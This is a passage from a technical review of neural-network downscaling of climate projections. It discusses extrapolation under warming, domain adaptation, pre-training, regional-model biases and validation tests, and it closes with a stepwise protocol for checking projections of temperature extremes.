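| CanESM2, CanRCM4 | 1.32 → 1.24 (12%) | 1.36 → 1.28 (11%) | 1.41 → 1.34 (9%) |
| EC-EARTH, RCA4 | 3.27 → 3.20 (4%) | 3.23 → 3.13 (6%) | 3.20 → 3.09 (7%) |

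The adapted network had the lowest error in all nine cases. The other baselines were interpolation, three statistical bias corrections, the network followed by quantile delta mapping, and the network trained with a GAN. For CanESM2 and RCA4, errors were about 6 °C with interpolation and 2.4–2.9 °C with the statistical corrections.

Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptation helps most when the shift is strongest, which holds for two of the three model pairs. For the third, CanESM2 and CanRCM4, the relative gain shrank from 12% to 9% as the climate warmed.

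The shift also appears to cause only a small part of the error. With CanESM2 and RCA4, the region warmed by another 4 °C between the first and last test periods, but the unadapted network's error rose by only 0.1 °C. With EC-EARTH and RCA4, the error fell. Most of the error probably comes from days when the GCM and the RCM simulate different weather, which adaptation cannot correct. Adaptation's gain of 0.1 °C in 2006–2040, when the shift was smallest, suggests that the additional training signal may also stabilise the network more generally.

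The error fell most in the mountains, from about 3.1 to 2.5 °C in the highest terrain in 2071–2099. Predictions for the hottest days improved less. All versions of the network underestimated the 95th percentile of temperature over much of the country, and adaptation reduced this bias mainly in parts of the centre and east. Wang and colleagues suggest that the alignment relies mostly on ordinary days and contains little information about extremes. They did not calculate the climate-change signal, so the results do not show how much of the RCM's warming each method reproduced.

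Domain adaptation addresses the change in the inputs from present to future, but it can make predictions worse if the relation between the inputs and the local climate also changes. Suppose a mountain cell was 6 °C colder than the interpolated GCM temperature in past winters, partly because of snow, and the difference shrinks to 4 °C when the snow disappears. A network that treats future winters like past ones will still subtract about 6 °C, so its predictions will be about 2 °C too cold. Wang and colleagues warn of such negative transfer and expect the method to work best for shifts of intermediate size. They left out rainfall because its distribution changed too little in their simulations for the classifier to detect much difference.

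### A linear part for the trend

The interpolated temperature in Wang and colleagues' network may be as important as the classifier. It gives the network a linear part with a fixed slope, so each degree of warming in the GCM adds a degree to the prediction before the rest of the network contributes anything. If a uniform cold bias had caused the entire rise in the unadapted network's squared error for CanESM2 and RCA4, that bias would be about 0.7 °C, or a sixth of the additional 4 °C of warming. Doury and colleagues' U-Net missed a far larger share of the warming when trained only on the past, although the two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison.

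A drawback of the fixed slope is that if mountains or coasts warm faster or more slowly than the GCM's grid cell, the network has to supply the difference, which it can learn only from historical data.

EnScale-linex, one of the 40 models in the benchmark by Rampal and colleagues, estimates the slopes instead of fixing them. With historical-only training, the linear model carries the warming and the network adds the residuals, using predictors without their trend:

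*ŷ* = *a* + *bx* + *g*(*x* − trend)

Here *a* + *bx* is the linear model and *g* is the network. If *b* is 1.1 and the air aloft warms by 4 °C, the linear part adds 4.4 °C to the local temperature. The network receives a future July day with 22 °C aloft as an 18 °C day, a common value in the training data, and adds the residual it learned for such days.

If drier soils added 1 °C to the residual on hot days, the true warming on those days would be 5.4 °C, but the model would still predict 4.4 °C. Errors in *b*, which valley fog or overlapping predictors can cause, also directly bias the climate-change signal.

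Splitting a prediction into a mean and a remainder helps with extrapolation only if the part that predicts the mean can extrapolate. ResGAN and CorrDiff, for example, use a U-Net to predict the mean. Rampal and colleagues do not discuss EnScale-linex's projected warming separately, so it is unclear whether its linear part closed the gap.

Linear-plus-residual designs need no future data, but they don't correct the GCM's historical biases. They pass on errors in the GCM's mean almost unchanged, so the predictors still need to be adjusted first.

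### Pre-training and fine-tuning in Spain

Spain's national climate scenarios include projections from DeepESD, and regional agencies often want similar projections for their own weather stations. Training a separate network for each set of stations can give conflicting results, especially where records are short. González-Abad, Iturbide and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training for deep statistical climate downscaling*, tested whether a single national network could be a common starting point.

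DeepESD was first pre-trained on ERA5 predictors and the 5 km national temperature and rainfall grids, then fine-tuned on station records. Partial fine-tuning updated only the final dense layer and kept the convolutional layers fixed, while full fine-tuning updated all the weights. A third set of networks was trained on the station data alone.

One set of stations covered all of mainland Spain, and the other covered Catalonia, with 114 temperature stations and only ten years of training data. The researchers reduced the last convolutional layer from ten filters to one, which cut the number of weights from 284 million to 28 million and lowered the risk of learning chance relations.

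With the full national record, the three approaches had similar errors in 2011–2020. When the researchers randomly deleted 90% of the station observations, the networks that had been pre-trained and then fine-tuned had clearly smaller errors than those trained from scratch. To predict rainfall in Catalonia, the networks trained from scratch relied heavily on conditions over central Spain, whereas the fine-tuned ones gave more weight to the Mediterranean, an important source of the region's moisture.

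The projections also became more consistent across copies of the same version. The team trained ten copies of each version and used them to downscale EC-Earth3-Veg under SSP3-7.0. The projected changes in TXx and TNn varied most among the copies trained from scratch and least, with almost no spread, among those with fixed convolutional layers.

The spread is small largely because of the method. With the convolutional layers fixed, the dense layer is a linear regression for each station, with about 1,300 inputs and roughly 10,000 training days, so every run should reach nearly the same weights. All ten copies also share the same convolutional layers, so if those layers respond too weakly to unusual warmth, all ten projections will have that error, and their agreement will make it harder to notice. The TNn projections still had a different geographical pattern from the GCM's, as in the earlier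 Spanish study.

Pre-training in this form reduces the random variation that short records cause, but it addresses neither the reanalysis-to-model shift nor the present-to-future shift. Both datasets come from the past, and the team still had to adjust the GCM predictors. Pre-training on much larger weather datasets has not solved the extrapolation problem. Prithvi-UNet-orog, which fine-tunes a large weather model developed by NASA and IBM, still underestimated the warming of the hottest day in the benchmark.

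Another option is to pre-train a network on RCM simulations of the past and future and then fine-tune it on observations. In their CORDEX review, Rampal and colleagues note that training large pre-trained weather models on future simulations might improve the models' response to warming, but that few researchers have explored this.

### Biases from the regional model

A network can learn only the RCM's behaviour from simulated years. Emulators reproduce the RCM's biases by design, and Rampal and colleagues scored the benchmark models on how well they did so. Benestad points out that different RCMs can give different regional climates even when the same GCM drives them. A perfect emulator of an RCM that holds air pollution constant would reproduce that RCM's weaker warming over Europe. Most RCMs also do not simulate thunderstorms explicitly. Newer models with grids of a few kilometres do,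 and they simulate summer rainfall differently.

A correction against observations can remove the historical part of such a bias, but not an error in the response to warming. Suppose an RCM dries its soils too quickly, so that its hottest days are 1 °C too cool in the past and 1 °C too warm in the future:

| | Real climate | RCM and perfect emulator | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TXx, past | 36 °C | 35 °C | 36 °C |
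| TXx, future | 40 °C | 41 °C | 42 °C |
| Change | 4 °C | 6 °C | 6 °C |

The correction adds 1 °C in both periods. The historical values then match the observations, but the future values are 2 °C too hot, compared with 1 °C too hot without the correction. The emulator would have scored perfectly in a pseudo-reality test.

The correction also has to extrapolate to days hotter than any in the observed record. An emulator therefore moves the stationarity assumption from the network to the correction of its output. This may be an improvement, since an RCM's bias can be more stable than a neural network's behaviour outside its training range, but past observations cannot confirm that it is.

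Correcting a network's output can also make individual days less accurate. When Wang and colleagues applied quantile delta mapping to their unadapted network, the mean squared error rose slightly for CanESM2 and RCA4, fell slightly for CanESM2 and CanRCM4, and rose by 62–74% for EC-EARTH and RCA4. This is probably because a network trained on squared error smooths its predictions most where the GCM and RCM agree least. The mapping restores the missing spread but does not put the extremes on the right days.

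When the training data mix observed and simulated years, a network can also mistake the difference between the two sources for climate change. For example, if it learns the past from reanalysis and the future from an RCM that is always 1 °C too warm, it might project 5 °C of warming where the RCM projects 4 °C. Researchers can avoid this by correcting the RCM against the reanalysis for a period that both cover before combining the data. Ivanov and colleagues do not describe in their abstract how they joined the two sources.

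Future simulations also extend the training range only as far as the warming they include. Rampal and colleagues warn that an emulator trained on historical years and a moderate scenario such as SSP2-4.5 may struggle with the hotter climate of SSP5-8.5. A team that can run only one RCM simulation for training should therefore choose a high-emissions scenario, since the network can then interpolate to milder ones.

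Even the observations used for the final correction introduce uncertainty. Rampal and colleagues cite research in which the choice of observational dataset substantially changed the downscaled climate-change signal, particularly for extremes.

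## Tests to run before a projection is used

Training on simulations of future climate widens the range of conditions a network learns from, but many projections still come from networks trained only on past observations. An emulator may also be applied to a GCM or scenario that its training data did not cover. Researchers cannot yet check either kind of projection against observations, but they can test a network under conditions that resemble the projection in one respect, such as hotter summers, an unfamiliar GCM or a simulated future with known local temperatures. Each test can miss some errors, so a network can pass several and still project the wrong change in TXx.

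| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Holding out the warmest years | A weak or exaggerated response to heat, measured against real observations | GCM errors, and heat beyond the warmest observed years |
| Comparing the change with the driving GCM's | Large distortions of the warming in the projection itself | Errors that the GCM and the network share |
| Pseudo-reality | Errors in the projected change, measured against a known answer | Errors in the simulation that stands in for reality |
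| A second driving GCM | Corrections that fit only one GCM | Weaknesses that appear with every GCM |
| A linear baseline | Error that a flexible model adds outside its training range | Errors from missing predictors, which affect both models |
| Repeated training runs | Responses that the training data do not determine | A bias common to all runs |
| Distance between training and target data | Unfamiliar inputs, before anyone runs a projection | Changes in the relation between the inputs and the local climate |
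| Physical checks | Impossible outputs | Outputs that are possible but wrong |

### Holding out the warmest years

The usual test evaluates the network on years it did not train on. CORDEX (2024) asks for such a test in its draft protocol for statistical downscaling. A team trains the network on 1979–1999 to predict 2000–2020, trains again on 2000–2020 to predict 1979–1999, and joins the two predictions into one series. The protocol does not require a test in a warmer climate.

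Joining the series can also hide a weak response to warming. Suppose the hottest days were 0.8 °C hotter in the second period than in the first, and a network reproduces 70% of any warming. It will be 0.24 °C too cool in the later years when trained on the early ones, and 0.24 °C too warm in the early years when trained on the later ones. The average bias of the joined series is zero, but the predicted difference between the two periods is only 0.32 °C instead of 0.8 °C. Comparing the predicted and observed differences between the two halves is therefore a useful test, and a team that follows the protocol already has the data for it.

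A harder version is to rank the years by summer upper-air temperature, train the model on the cooler years and test it on the warmest fifth. For TNn, the held-out years should be those with the mildest winters, because warming makes the coldest nights milder.

The temperature difference between the held-out period and the training data matters more than the number of years held out. Schillinger and colleagues tested their emulator, EnScale, on the held-out decade 2090–2099. In the model pairs with strong warming, that decade was on average only 0.77 °C warmer than the last decade in the training data. EnScale still underestimated the warming over land by about 5–10%, possibly because its data transformation was not designed for values far outside the training range.

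A hot summer in the observed record is also an imperfect substitute for a warmer climate. It is usually hot because of persistent high pressure and dry soil, whereas a summer in 2080 can be just as hot under ordinary weather. A network may work in one case and fail in the other.

### How far the future lies from the training data

A distance measure puts a number on how unfamiliar the inputs are. One such measure, the proxy-A distance, uses a classifier that tries to tell two datasets apart. If *e* is the share of cases that the classifier labels wrongly, the distance is

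*d*_A = 2 − 4*e*

A classifier that can only guess is wrong half the time, which gives a distance of 0. One that is always right gives a distance of 2.

In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025) applied this measure to California wildfires. They trained models on 17,910 fire days between 2003 and 2020 to predict the probability that a fire would grow by more than 10,000 acres in a day. To estimate the effect of climate change, they ran the models on the same days with temperature, air dryness and the moisture of dead vegetation altered to match another climate. The distance from present-day conditions was 0.405 for the pre-industrial climate and 1.378 for the end of the century under SSP5-8.5, a very high emissions scenario.

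These distances correspond to classifier errors of about 40% and 16%. The same errors would result if the two climates differed only in the mean of one normally distributed variable, by about 0.5 and 2 standard deviations.

The models' errors grew with distance from the present-day climate. In simulations with known probabilities, the typical gap between the average predicted and true probability was about 0.001 for the pre-industrial climate and 0.006 for the late-century one. A model's calibration on present-day data also predicted its accuracy in estimating the effect of climate change much less well for the late-century climate. The median correlation between calibration error and the error in the estimated effect was 0.76 in the pre-industrial comparison but only 0.36 in the late-century one.

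A downscaling study could measure the distance between ERA5 predictors and the GCM's adjusted predictors for the same historical period, and the distance between the GCM's historical and future predictors. A classifier used to measure these distances should be tested on blocks of years that it did not train on, as Chou and colleagues did with three-year blocks, because neighbouring days are too alike to split between training and test data.

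Neither distance has a known threshold for failure. A classifier trained on whole maps might distinguish GCM fields by their smoothness alone and give a distance near 2, even if the smoothness hardly affects the downscaling network. This distance also weights every day equally, so a change confined to the hottest 1% of days would barely alter it. The classifier's probabilities for individual days are more useful here, because they identify future days with few counterparts in the training period.

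Marey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is more*, linked distance directly to error. They trained 24 versions of a U-Net on one to eight months of data to turn 32 km reanalysis fields into 1 km maps around Montreal and Ottawa. Their distance *d* is the separation between the average temperature and humidity of the training months and those of the test month, measured in standard deviations of the training data. On months that the network had not seen, the root mean square error of temperature followed

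error = 0.83 + 2.95*d* (°C)

The distance between the training and test data explained 90% of the variation in error, and the amount of training data explained 7%. A network trained on one July had an error of about 27 °C in January. Adding a second July did not reduce this error, but adding two Mays to the two Julys reduced it to about 14 °C. Beyond a distance of about 0.8, the network did worse than simple interpolation.

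The formula does not transfer to climate projections. It is based on only eight distinct months and was least reliable for January, which had the coldest conditions. A distance between averages also gives little information about extremes. If daily temperatures over a whole year have a standard deviation of 10 °C, a warming of 4 °C gives a distance of only 0.4, but it can make the hottest days hotter than any in the record. For TXx, the distance should therefore be calculated for summer days alone.

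### The robustness gap

A pseudo-reality test gives a network's error in a simulated future, but part of that error may have nothing to do with training on the past. If summer storms become heavier, for example, every model's error in millimetres will tend to grow. Largeau, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Extreme Precipitation Super-Resolution Across Climates*, separate the two causes by training the same kind of model twice, once on the present and once on the future, and testing both on the future:

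robustness gap = E[ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*_present)] − E[ℓ(*y*, *ŷ*_future)]

Here *y* is the true future value, *ŷ*_present and *ŷ*_future are the predictions of the present-trained and future-trained models, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average over the map. A gap near zero means that training on the past did little harm.

Largeau and colleagues studied hourly summer rainfall over Switzerland. An RCM with 2.2 km cells simulated the summers of 1999–2009. A second run repeated the same weather with warming and moistening added at the edges of the region, to represent 2079–2089 under RCP8.5. For each climate, they took the largest hourly total of each June, July and August, which gave 33 values per grid point. They then averaged the rainfall onto coarser grids and trained statistical models to recover the fine-scale distribution of these maxima from the coarse-scale distribution and the terrain.

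They described the maxima with the generalised extreme value distribution, which has a location *μ*, a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ*. The shape controls how heavy the upper tail is. The value that a share *α* of the maxima stay below is

*q*(*α*) = *μ* + (*σ*/*ξ*) [(−ln *α*)^(−*ξ*) − 1]

To calculate the gap at one quantile, they compared the true future *q* with the two predictions *q̂* using the pinball loss:

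- *α*(*q* − *q̂*) if the prediction is too low
- (1 − *α*)(*q̂* − *q*) if the prediction is too high

Suppose the true 95th percentile at some location is 40 mm. The future-trained model predicts 41 mm, so its loss is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 mm. The present-trained model predicts 35 mm, so its loss is 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 mm, and the gap is 4.70 mm. If the present-trained model had predicted 45 mm, its loss would have been 0.25 mm and the gap only 0.20 mm. At high quantiles, the measure gives heavy weight to underestimates and very little to overestimates. A study that uses it should also report the difference between the predicted and true values.

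The difference between the two predictions is approximately the sum of contributions from the three parameters. The table shows why these contributions change with the quantile, using a shape of 0.19, which the flexible model learned from the present climate, and an illustrative scale of 8 mm.

| Quantile | Location 1 mm higher | Scale 1 mm higher | Shape 0.25 instead of 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | +1.0 mm | +0.4 mm | +0.03 mm |
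| 90th | +1.0 mm | +2.8 mm | +1.7 mm |
| 99th | +1.0 mm | +7.3 mm | +10.3 mm |

When Largeau and colleagues retrained the flexible model on the future climate, the shape parameter rose from 0.19 to 0.25. They had used a single value for the whole map, independent of any inputs, because 33 maxima are too few to estimate the shape reliably at each place. The present-trained model therefore could not make the tail heavier in a warmer climate. The gap between the two models was small for most quantiles but grew markedly above the 90th percentile, mainly because of the scale and shape parameters.

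The comparison also tested the flexible model against a linear baseline. Each input affects the parameters through a smooth curve in the flexible model and through a straight line in the linear one. The table gives the average Cramér–von Mises error, which measures the mismatch between predicted and simulated distributions (lower is better), for models trained on the present climate. The present-day figures are for areas left out of training.

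| Coarse grid | Flexible, present | Flexible, future | Linear, present | Linear, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 km | 3.61 | 5.18 | 3.67 | 4.39 |
| 26 km | 5.51 | 10.10 | 5.31 | 7.12 |
| 53 km | 6.05 | 12.57 | 6.74 | 7.60 |

In the present climate, the two models had similar accuracy, and the flexible one was better on two of the three grids. In the future climate, the linear model was better on all three. At 13 km, both kinds of model had similar errors in the future climate when trained on it, so the flexible form was adequate. It lost more accuracy than the linear model only when trained on the past climate.

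Simple models do not always generalise better. Largeau and colleagues cite a rainfall study in which random forests did better in a warmer climate than both linear models and convolutional networks. Their own test was fairly easy, because the future run repeated past weather patterns and the coarse input came from the same simulation as the fine output. Their results for the highest quantiles are uncertain, because the 99th percentile of monthly maxima is exceeded about once in 33 summers and the record covers 11.

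The same calculation would work for TXx with any network. The future-trained copy needs to be tested on future years held out of its training, or its advantage will partly reflect memorised data. Rampal and colleagues made a similar comparison between models trained only on historical data and emulators, but their emulators also had twice as many training years.

### A second driving model

Pseudo-reality tests are more informative when they vary the source of the predictors as well as the climate. In their CORDEX review, Rampal and colleagues describe a two-by-two design, with perfect or raw GCM predictors in one direction and the training GCM or an unseen GCM in the other. Suppose a network's errors in the projected change of TXx are as follows:

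| | Training GCM | Unseen GCM |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictors | −0.5 °C | −0.6 °C |
| Raw GCM predictors | −0.9 °C | −1.4 °C |

With perfect predictors, the network falls short by about 0.5 °C whichever GCM drives the RCM, which suggests an extrapolation error. Raw predictors add 0.4 °C to the shortfall for the training GCM and 0.8 °C for the unseen one, so the mismatch between GCM and RCM is larger for the unseen GCM. Some of this added shortfall may not be network error, because a GCM can warm less than the RCM it drives.

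The design works only for networks trained on simulations, since it needs an RCM run for each GCM. Applying an ERA5-trained network to a second GCM shows whether a strange result recurs, as the U-Net's weak TXx warming did in Spain, but there is no true value to compare the result with. A pseudo-reality version of the network provides one, if it uses the same predictors, number of training years and rule for stopping training as the ERA5-trained network.

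In a pseudo-reality test, such as the benchmark of Rampal and colleagues, a network scores better if it reproduces the biases of the regional climate model (RCM). Repeating the test with a second RCM reduces this problem.

### Why agreement between networks does not prove them right

Training a network several times from different starting weights takes little computation. González-Abad and Baño-Medina (2023), in *Deep Ensembles to Improve Uncertainty Quantification of Statistical Downscaling Models*, tested what this adds under climate change. They trained ten DeepESD networks on 1980–2002 from an RCM simulation of western North America, then compared their predictions with the same simulation up to 2100.

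With the distributional loss, each network *m* predicts a mean *μₘ* and a standard deviation *σₘ* for each point and day. A deep ensemble combines *M* of them:

*μ*\* = (1/*M*) Σ *μₘ*

*σ*\*² = (1/*M*) Σ *σₘ*² + (1/*M*) Σ (*μₘ* − *μ*\*)²

The first part of the variance is the spread each network predicts around its own estimate, and the second is how much the networks' estimates differ from one another. If the estimates differ more on unusually hot days, the ensemble gives a wider range for those days.

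The ensemble of networks helped most when the climate differed most from the training data. On summer days, it barely reduced the error in 2006–2040 but reduced it by about 0.1 °C in 2071–2100. The share of true temperatures inside the 95% range rose by 4% in the first period and 11% in the last. The error stopped falling after three or four networks, and the share inside the range stopped rising after five or six.

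In theory, the error should plateau early as networks are added. If all the networks share a bias *b* and their predictions vary around it with variance *v*, the expected squared error of the average of *M* networks is *b*² + *v*/*M*, plus a term for weather that no network could predict. With a shared bias of −1 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C between runs, and leaving out the weather term, the typical error is 1.12 °C for one network and 1.03 °C for four, and it stays above 1 °C however many are added.

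For one location, González-Abad and Baño-Medina show that a single network's projection for the summer of 2100 was too cool, while an ensemble's was not. Averaging cannot remove a bias that every member shares, so the single network was probably cooler than most of the other networks.

Networks trained on the same data tend to share biases, as the copies of the Spanish U-Net and most of the benchmark's historical-only models did for TXx. Agreement between runs therefore shows only that training gives a repeatable answer, though disagreement is still a good reason to distrust a projection.

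Comparing models of different designs reveals more than training one design repeatedly. In the wildfire study, six models had almost the same skill at distinguishing extreme fire days, but on two thirds of those days their estimates differed on whether climate change since the pre-industrial period had raised or lowered the risk. Their estimates for all days together matched in direction, so Chou and colleagues recommend aggregate estimates over claims about single events. The same caution applies to a downscaled map of one future heatwave.

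### Physical checks

Some errors show up without reference data. On any day, the minimum temperature cannot exceed the mean, and the mean cannot exceed the maximum. Separate networks for the three variables do not enforce this order. On an overcast day with a minimum of 12 °C, a mean of 13 °C and a maximum of 14 °C, predicting the minimum just over half a degree too high and the mean just over half a degree too low puts the minimum above the mean.

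In *Multi-Variable Hard Physical Constraints for Climate Model Downscaling* (2023), González-Abad, Hernández-García and colleagues counted violations of physical constraints between variables over Europe. They trained U-Nets and DeepESD networks on reanalysis and observations for 1980–2000, tested them on 2001–2005, and then downscaled a global climate model's projection to 2100 under RCP8.5. Violations were rare in the training years, jumped in the test years and kept rising through the century. The U-Net's ten runs also diverged more over time.

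The researchers attribute the jump in 2001–2005 to unfamiliar conditions. That period was only slightly warmer than the training years, so much of the jump probably reflects the usual loss of accuracy on days outside the training set. The continued rise to 2100 is better evidence of poor extrapolation.

Predicting minimum, mean and maximum temperature with one network greatly reduced violations of their order in the U-Net, but much less in DeepESD, whose dense layer has separate weights for each variable. Changing the output layer removed the violations entirely. With this change, the network predicts the minimum, a non-negative difference between the minimum and the mean, and another between the mean and the maximum. Adding these differences to the minimum always gives the right order. Accuracy on the test years stayed the same for the U-Net and improved for DeepESD.

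Preventing daily minimum temperature from exceeding the maximum improves the product, but it also removes violations that could reveal other errors. A constrained network can underestimate TXx by 1.5 °C and still satisfy the constraint. It is therefore worth first counting violations year by year in an unconstrained version and checking whether they cluster on hot days. A related check compares the change in the daily temperature range with the GCM's. In the Spanish projections, days warmed more relative to nights than in the GCM, which would not have violated the constraint.

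### Added detail or error?

The driving GCM is the only reference available for a real projection, and researchers disagree about how closely a downscaled change should follow it. González-Abad and Gutiérrez warn that poor generalisation can produce "trend artifacts", which alter the climate-change signal. The argument for trusting the GCM is that all the network's information about future warming comes from it, so the network's output is not independent evidence that Spain, for example, will warm less than the GCM projects.

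The opposing argument is that downscaling exists because the GCM misrepresents coasts, mountains and valleys. The networks projected weaker TNn warming for Spain, and that case remains unsettled.

The spatial scale of a departure from the GCM's warming is often the best clue to its cause if, as in the European study, terrain and coasts are expected to alter the warming locally but not over a large region. A researcher can average the downscaled daily maps back to the GCM's grid, calculate TXx from the averaged maps and compare its change with the GCM's. The averaging comes first because different places can have their hottest day on different dates. If a cell warms by 5 °C in the GCM and the downscaled map shows 5.8 °C on the slopes and 4.6 °C in the valleys, with an average near 5 °C, the difference may be useful detail. If every part of the cell warms by about 3.3 °C in the downscaled map,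 extrapolation is a more likely cause.

The network may differ from the GCM over a large area for reasons other than extrapolation, so the scale of a difference is not enough to identify its cause. Suppose the GCM's surface warms by 5 °C but its air at 850 hPa warms by only 4 °C, because drier soils heat the lowest layer. A network that receives only upper-air predictors has no direct information about the extra degree. A linear regression with the same predictors would probably miss it too, so a shortfall in both models suggests missing predictors, while a shortfall in the network alone suggests a problem with its design.

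The network should also have been able to learn the proposed physical cause, which is doubtful for snow loss when the predictors include no snow variable. An RCM driven by the same GCM is a better guide to such effects because it simulates snow and soil, although it has its own errors. A departure is more credible if it also appears in the RCM, if it recurs with other network designs, and if it follows terrain or coastline instead of growing with temperature everywhere.

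### A protocol for temperature extremes

The tests below are ordered so that those requiring less work come before those requiring more, and so that the standard for passing is set before anyone sees a projection. This order is for a perfect-prognosis network and projections of TXx and TNn.

1. **Set the limit.** Choose the region, scenario and period, and the largest acceptable error in the projected change, for example 0.5 °C for TXx. Rampal and colleagues note that different uses need different levels of reliability.
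2. **Check the inputs.** Compare the GCM's adjusted historical predictors with ERA5, including year-to-year variability and the relation between heat and humidity. Then measure the distance from the training data to the future predictors, separately for summer and winter. Leave out GCMs that simulate the historical circulation badly.
3. **Hold out warm years.** Train the network and a linear regression on the cooler years, and test both on the warmest summers for TXx and the mildest winters for TNn. Look at the sign of the error as well as its size.
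4. **Run the pseudo-reality test.** Repeat the design on an RCM simulation, with the same predictors and length of record, and test it on the end of the century. Calculate the error in the change of each index and the robustness gap. Choose the design on this result, because the forty-model benchmark showed that historical rankings for temperature can reverse in a warmer climate.
5. **Change the source of the predictors.** Replace the perfect predictors with raw GCM fields, then use a second GCM that also has an RCM run.
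6. **Train the final network.** Use all the observed years, about ten starting points and at least one other design. Report the range of the projected changes, but not as the full uncertainty.
7. **Check the physics.** Count days on which the minimum, mean and maximum are out of order, and compare the change in the daily temperature range with the GCM's.
8. **Compare with the GCM on its own grid.** Investigate any departure larger than the limit from step 1 with the linear regression and, where one exists, an RCM simulation.
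9. **Decide separately for each index.** If the design fails for TXx but passes for average temperature, publish only the averages, or change the design and return to step 3. Do not multiply the projected change to make up for a shortfall found in pseudo-reality, because the shortfall can differ between regions, GCMs and levels of warming.
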